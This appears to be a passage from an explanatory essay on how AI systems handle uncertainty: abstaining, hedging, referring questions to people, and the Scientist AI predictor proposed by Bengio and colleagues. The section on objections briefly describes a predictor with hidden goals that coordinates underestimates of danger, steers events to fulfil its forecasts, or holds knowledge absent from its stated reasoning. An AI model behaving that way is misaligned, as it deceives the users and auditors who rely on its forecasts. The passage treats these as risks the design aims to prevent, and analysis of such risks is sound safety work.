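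Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, examined whether abstention affects how people use later advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then confirmed or changed their choice. One group learned that the AI would advise selectively and saw "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions, then received advice for the last two. The other group received advice for all eight.

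Earlier abstentions raised acceptance of this final advice from 38.2% to 53.3% among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention spares confident users the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement.

The AI's advice was always sound and its abstentions were random, so better advice can't explain the difference. But people in the comparison group received two recommendations to switch, even if they had already chosen an equally good option. This needless advice may have put confident users off, in which case the experiment overstates the benefit of abstaining.

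Users interviewed in *Learning from AVA* (2026) also had mixed reactions to abstentions by AVA, the specialist system whose refusals users came to see as a sign of reliability. One user called "I don't know" "half of the answer to what I am looking for", and others treated it as a prompt to rephrase their question. But another said they would turn to Google if AVA repeatedly abstained. An operator therefore has to consider that a user who gets no answer may look for one elsewhere.

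### When the law gives no single answer

"I don't know" can also misdescribe the problem. When set 3 gives two years for the bridge's opening, at least one is wrong, and a better record could show which. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* that more information wouldn't settle some legal questions, because the law leaves them open.

Their example involves three overlapping treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect marine genetic material from a coastal state's waters and from the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later develops a product from the data. Asked who owes what to whom, the system should be able to give three kinds of output:

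- **A definite answer:** governments must notify an international clearing house before anyone collects material on the high seas.
- **Competing obligations:** one treaty requires users of traditional knowledge to share the benefits with the community, but it excludes knowledge about resources from the high seas. The treaty that does cover the high seas leaves open how the two sets of rules fit together.
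- **A warning that the search may be incomplete:** the system may have missed relevant provisions.

Nanda and colleagues consider it unjust for a system to pick one reading without saying so, because small island states and Indigenous communities often lack lawyers who would notice that another reading might favour them.

Some legal philosophers, most famously Ronald Dworkin, have argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer. If so, the system is uncertain because it doesn't know that answer. Even then, it has good reason to present both readings and leave the choice to a court or the parties.

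Knowing which of the three outputs to give is harder. On 15 test questions, the best model found only 53% of the relevant treaty provisions. A provision it missed might resolve an apparent conflict or contradict an apparently definite answer. Nanda and colleagues suggest following the treaties' cross-references to find gaps, but they haven't tested whether a system can choose the right output.

### Hedges, narrower claims, questions and referrals

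A system that can't support a full answer can still offer something useful, such as a hedged answer like "The bridge probably opened in 1934." Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's answers. But "probably" might mean 55% or 95%, and many readers will remember only the date.

A narrower claim is often better because the evidence can fully support it. From set 1, the system can say that the builders finished in 1934. From set 3, it can report that the city's records give 1935 and a newspaper gives 1936. It should also say what is missing, since a reader who learns only that work ended in 1934 may assume the bridge opened then.

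A clarifying question helps when the user has the missing information, such as which of two bridges they mean, but not when the information is missing from the records. In medicine, most tests of language models supply all the clinical information before asking for a diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) instead evaluates which action a model chooses while the evidence is incomplete.

The system can also refer the question to a person. Kota's results suggest how to choose which questions to refer. The table shows how often the majority of the three models was right, depending on whether the models agreed and how confident they were.

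| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

A market could automatically settle the questions in the first row, which make up 47% of the total, and send the rest to people. Kota chose the confidence cut-off using these same questions, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. The thesis also didn't measure how accurately people would settle the remaining questions. Referral also takes time. At UMA, which settles many such contracts, a disputed case goes to a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours. That delay may be acceptable for a financial contract, but not for the ambulance driver.

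### A predictor that always gives a probability

A system can also answer every question with a probability instead of abstaining. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. LawZero, an organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. The predictor is "disinterested" in that its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

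The design's training data presents measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It presents almost everything else as a record that someone said something. For example, if a newspaper reports that a bridge opened in 1936, the training data includes "The newspaper stated that the bridge opened in 1936" as a fact. "The bridge opened in 1936" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

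A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for the records, such as "The newspaper misprinted the date". It must always include the original claim. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and can average over several sets of statements to reach its final answer.

The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given the data:

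*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context given in the question, *D*ₙ is the training data, and *P*₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data. The predictor's output, *Q*(*y* | *x*), approximates this target.

In a simplified version of set 3, the bridge opened in either 1935 or 1936, and both years start out equally likely. The city's records are right 90% of the time and the newspaper 80%, and their errors are independent. If the true year is 1935, the chance of seeing 1935 in the records and 1936 in the newspaper is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If it is 1936, the chance of seeing the same pair of dates is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The posterior probability of 1935 is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

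### Why its designers expect honesty

By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean calibrated and free of strategy. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

They argue that ordinary language models learn to imitate people, including people who flatter or deceive, and that later training rewards answers that please human raters. Their predictor should be less prone to imitate, because a record that someone made a claim doesn't count as evidence that the predictor should repeat it. Facts should also explain the data more simply. For example, a bridge's true opening date can account for dozens of reports that would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

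The training objective reaches its optimum only when *Q* equals the posterior, so a flattering answer that departs from the posterior worsens the score. Developers must also never reward or select a version of the predictor based on what happens after it releases its predictions. In an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, Robert Wiblin compared the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

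Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough computing power, the predictor will rarely be near-certain when the posterior is not. For example, it will rarely give a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, and a sceptic would mostly doubt that assumption.

### Objections to the predictor

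Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not reward the predictor for steering events to make its forecasts come true, because the training data are fixed before it makes any predictions for users. Some forecasts can still affect their own accuracy, as when a prediction of a bank run causes one. The system therefore looks for a probability that would still be right after people had heard it. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that auditors can inspect.

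Training might also accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. To cause serious planned harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and Bengio and colleagues argue that very few predictors would do this. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training score, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they haven't measured either.

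A third worry is that a model's answers may not reveal everything it has learned. The Explainer partly addresses this by putting the reasoning into sentences that people can inspect and that affect the final probability. Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor could still hold information that never appears in those sentences.

The largest uncertainty is practical, since the paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method for doing it, and no experiment shows that the predictor works as intended. Wiblin reports that critics worry the approach might arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system to rival the best models would cost billions. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once.

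### Does a probability make abstention unnecessary?

Bengio and colleagues' predictor never abstains, but the system around it refuses on safety grounds to release a prediction if doing so would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too much. They also describe a way to turn probabilities into verdicts of "True" near 1, "False" near 0 and "Unknown" in between. These match Jülich's three outputs but rely on thresholds instead of certificates. Someone still has to decide when the system should abstain by setting those thresholds.

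If the system reports the probability itself, each user can decide by their own standard whether to rely on the answer, and the ambulance driver can compare the two bridges. But this only helps if people take the probability seriously. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment readily adopted wrong answers, and the experiment didn't test whether a calibrated probability beside each answer would have made them more careful.

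A single probability also doesn't show whether evidence is missing, as in set 1, or conflicting, as in set 3. The Explainer's statements could help, but they come from the same system as the probability, so an auditor would still need the original records. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification, not a replacement for it.

For some questions, a system may have no probability to report. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, so it wouldn't cover a legal question that the law leaves open. The system could instead estimate how a particular court would rule, as long as it made clear that the estimate was a forecast.

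When a probability makes sense, the system can give it without presenting the most likely answer as established. Given set 1 and the figures for comparable bridges, it could reply, "The builders finished in 1934. About 70% of comparable bridges open in the year work ends, but I have no record of when this one opened."
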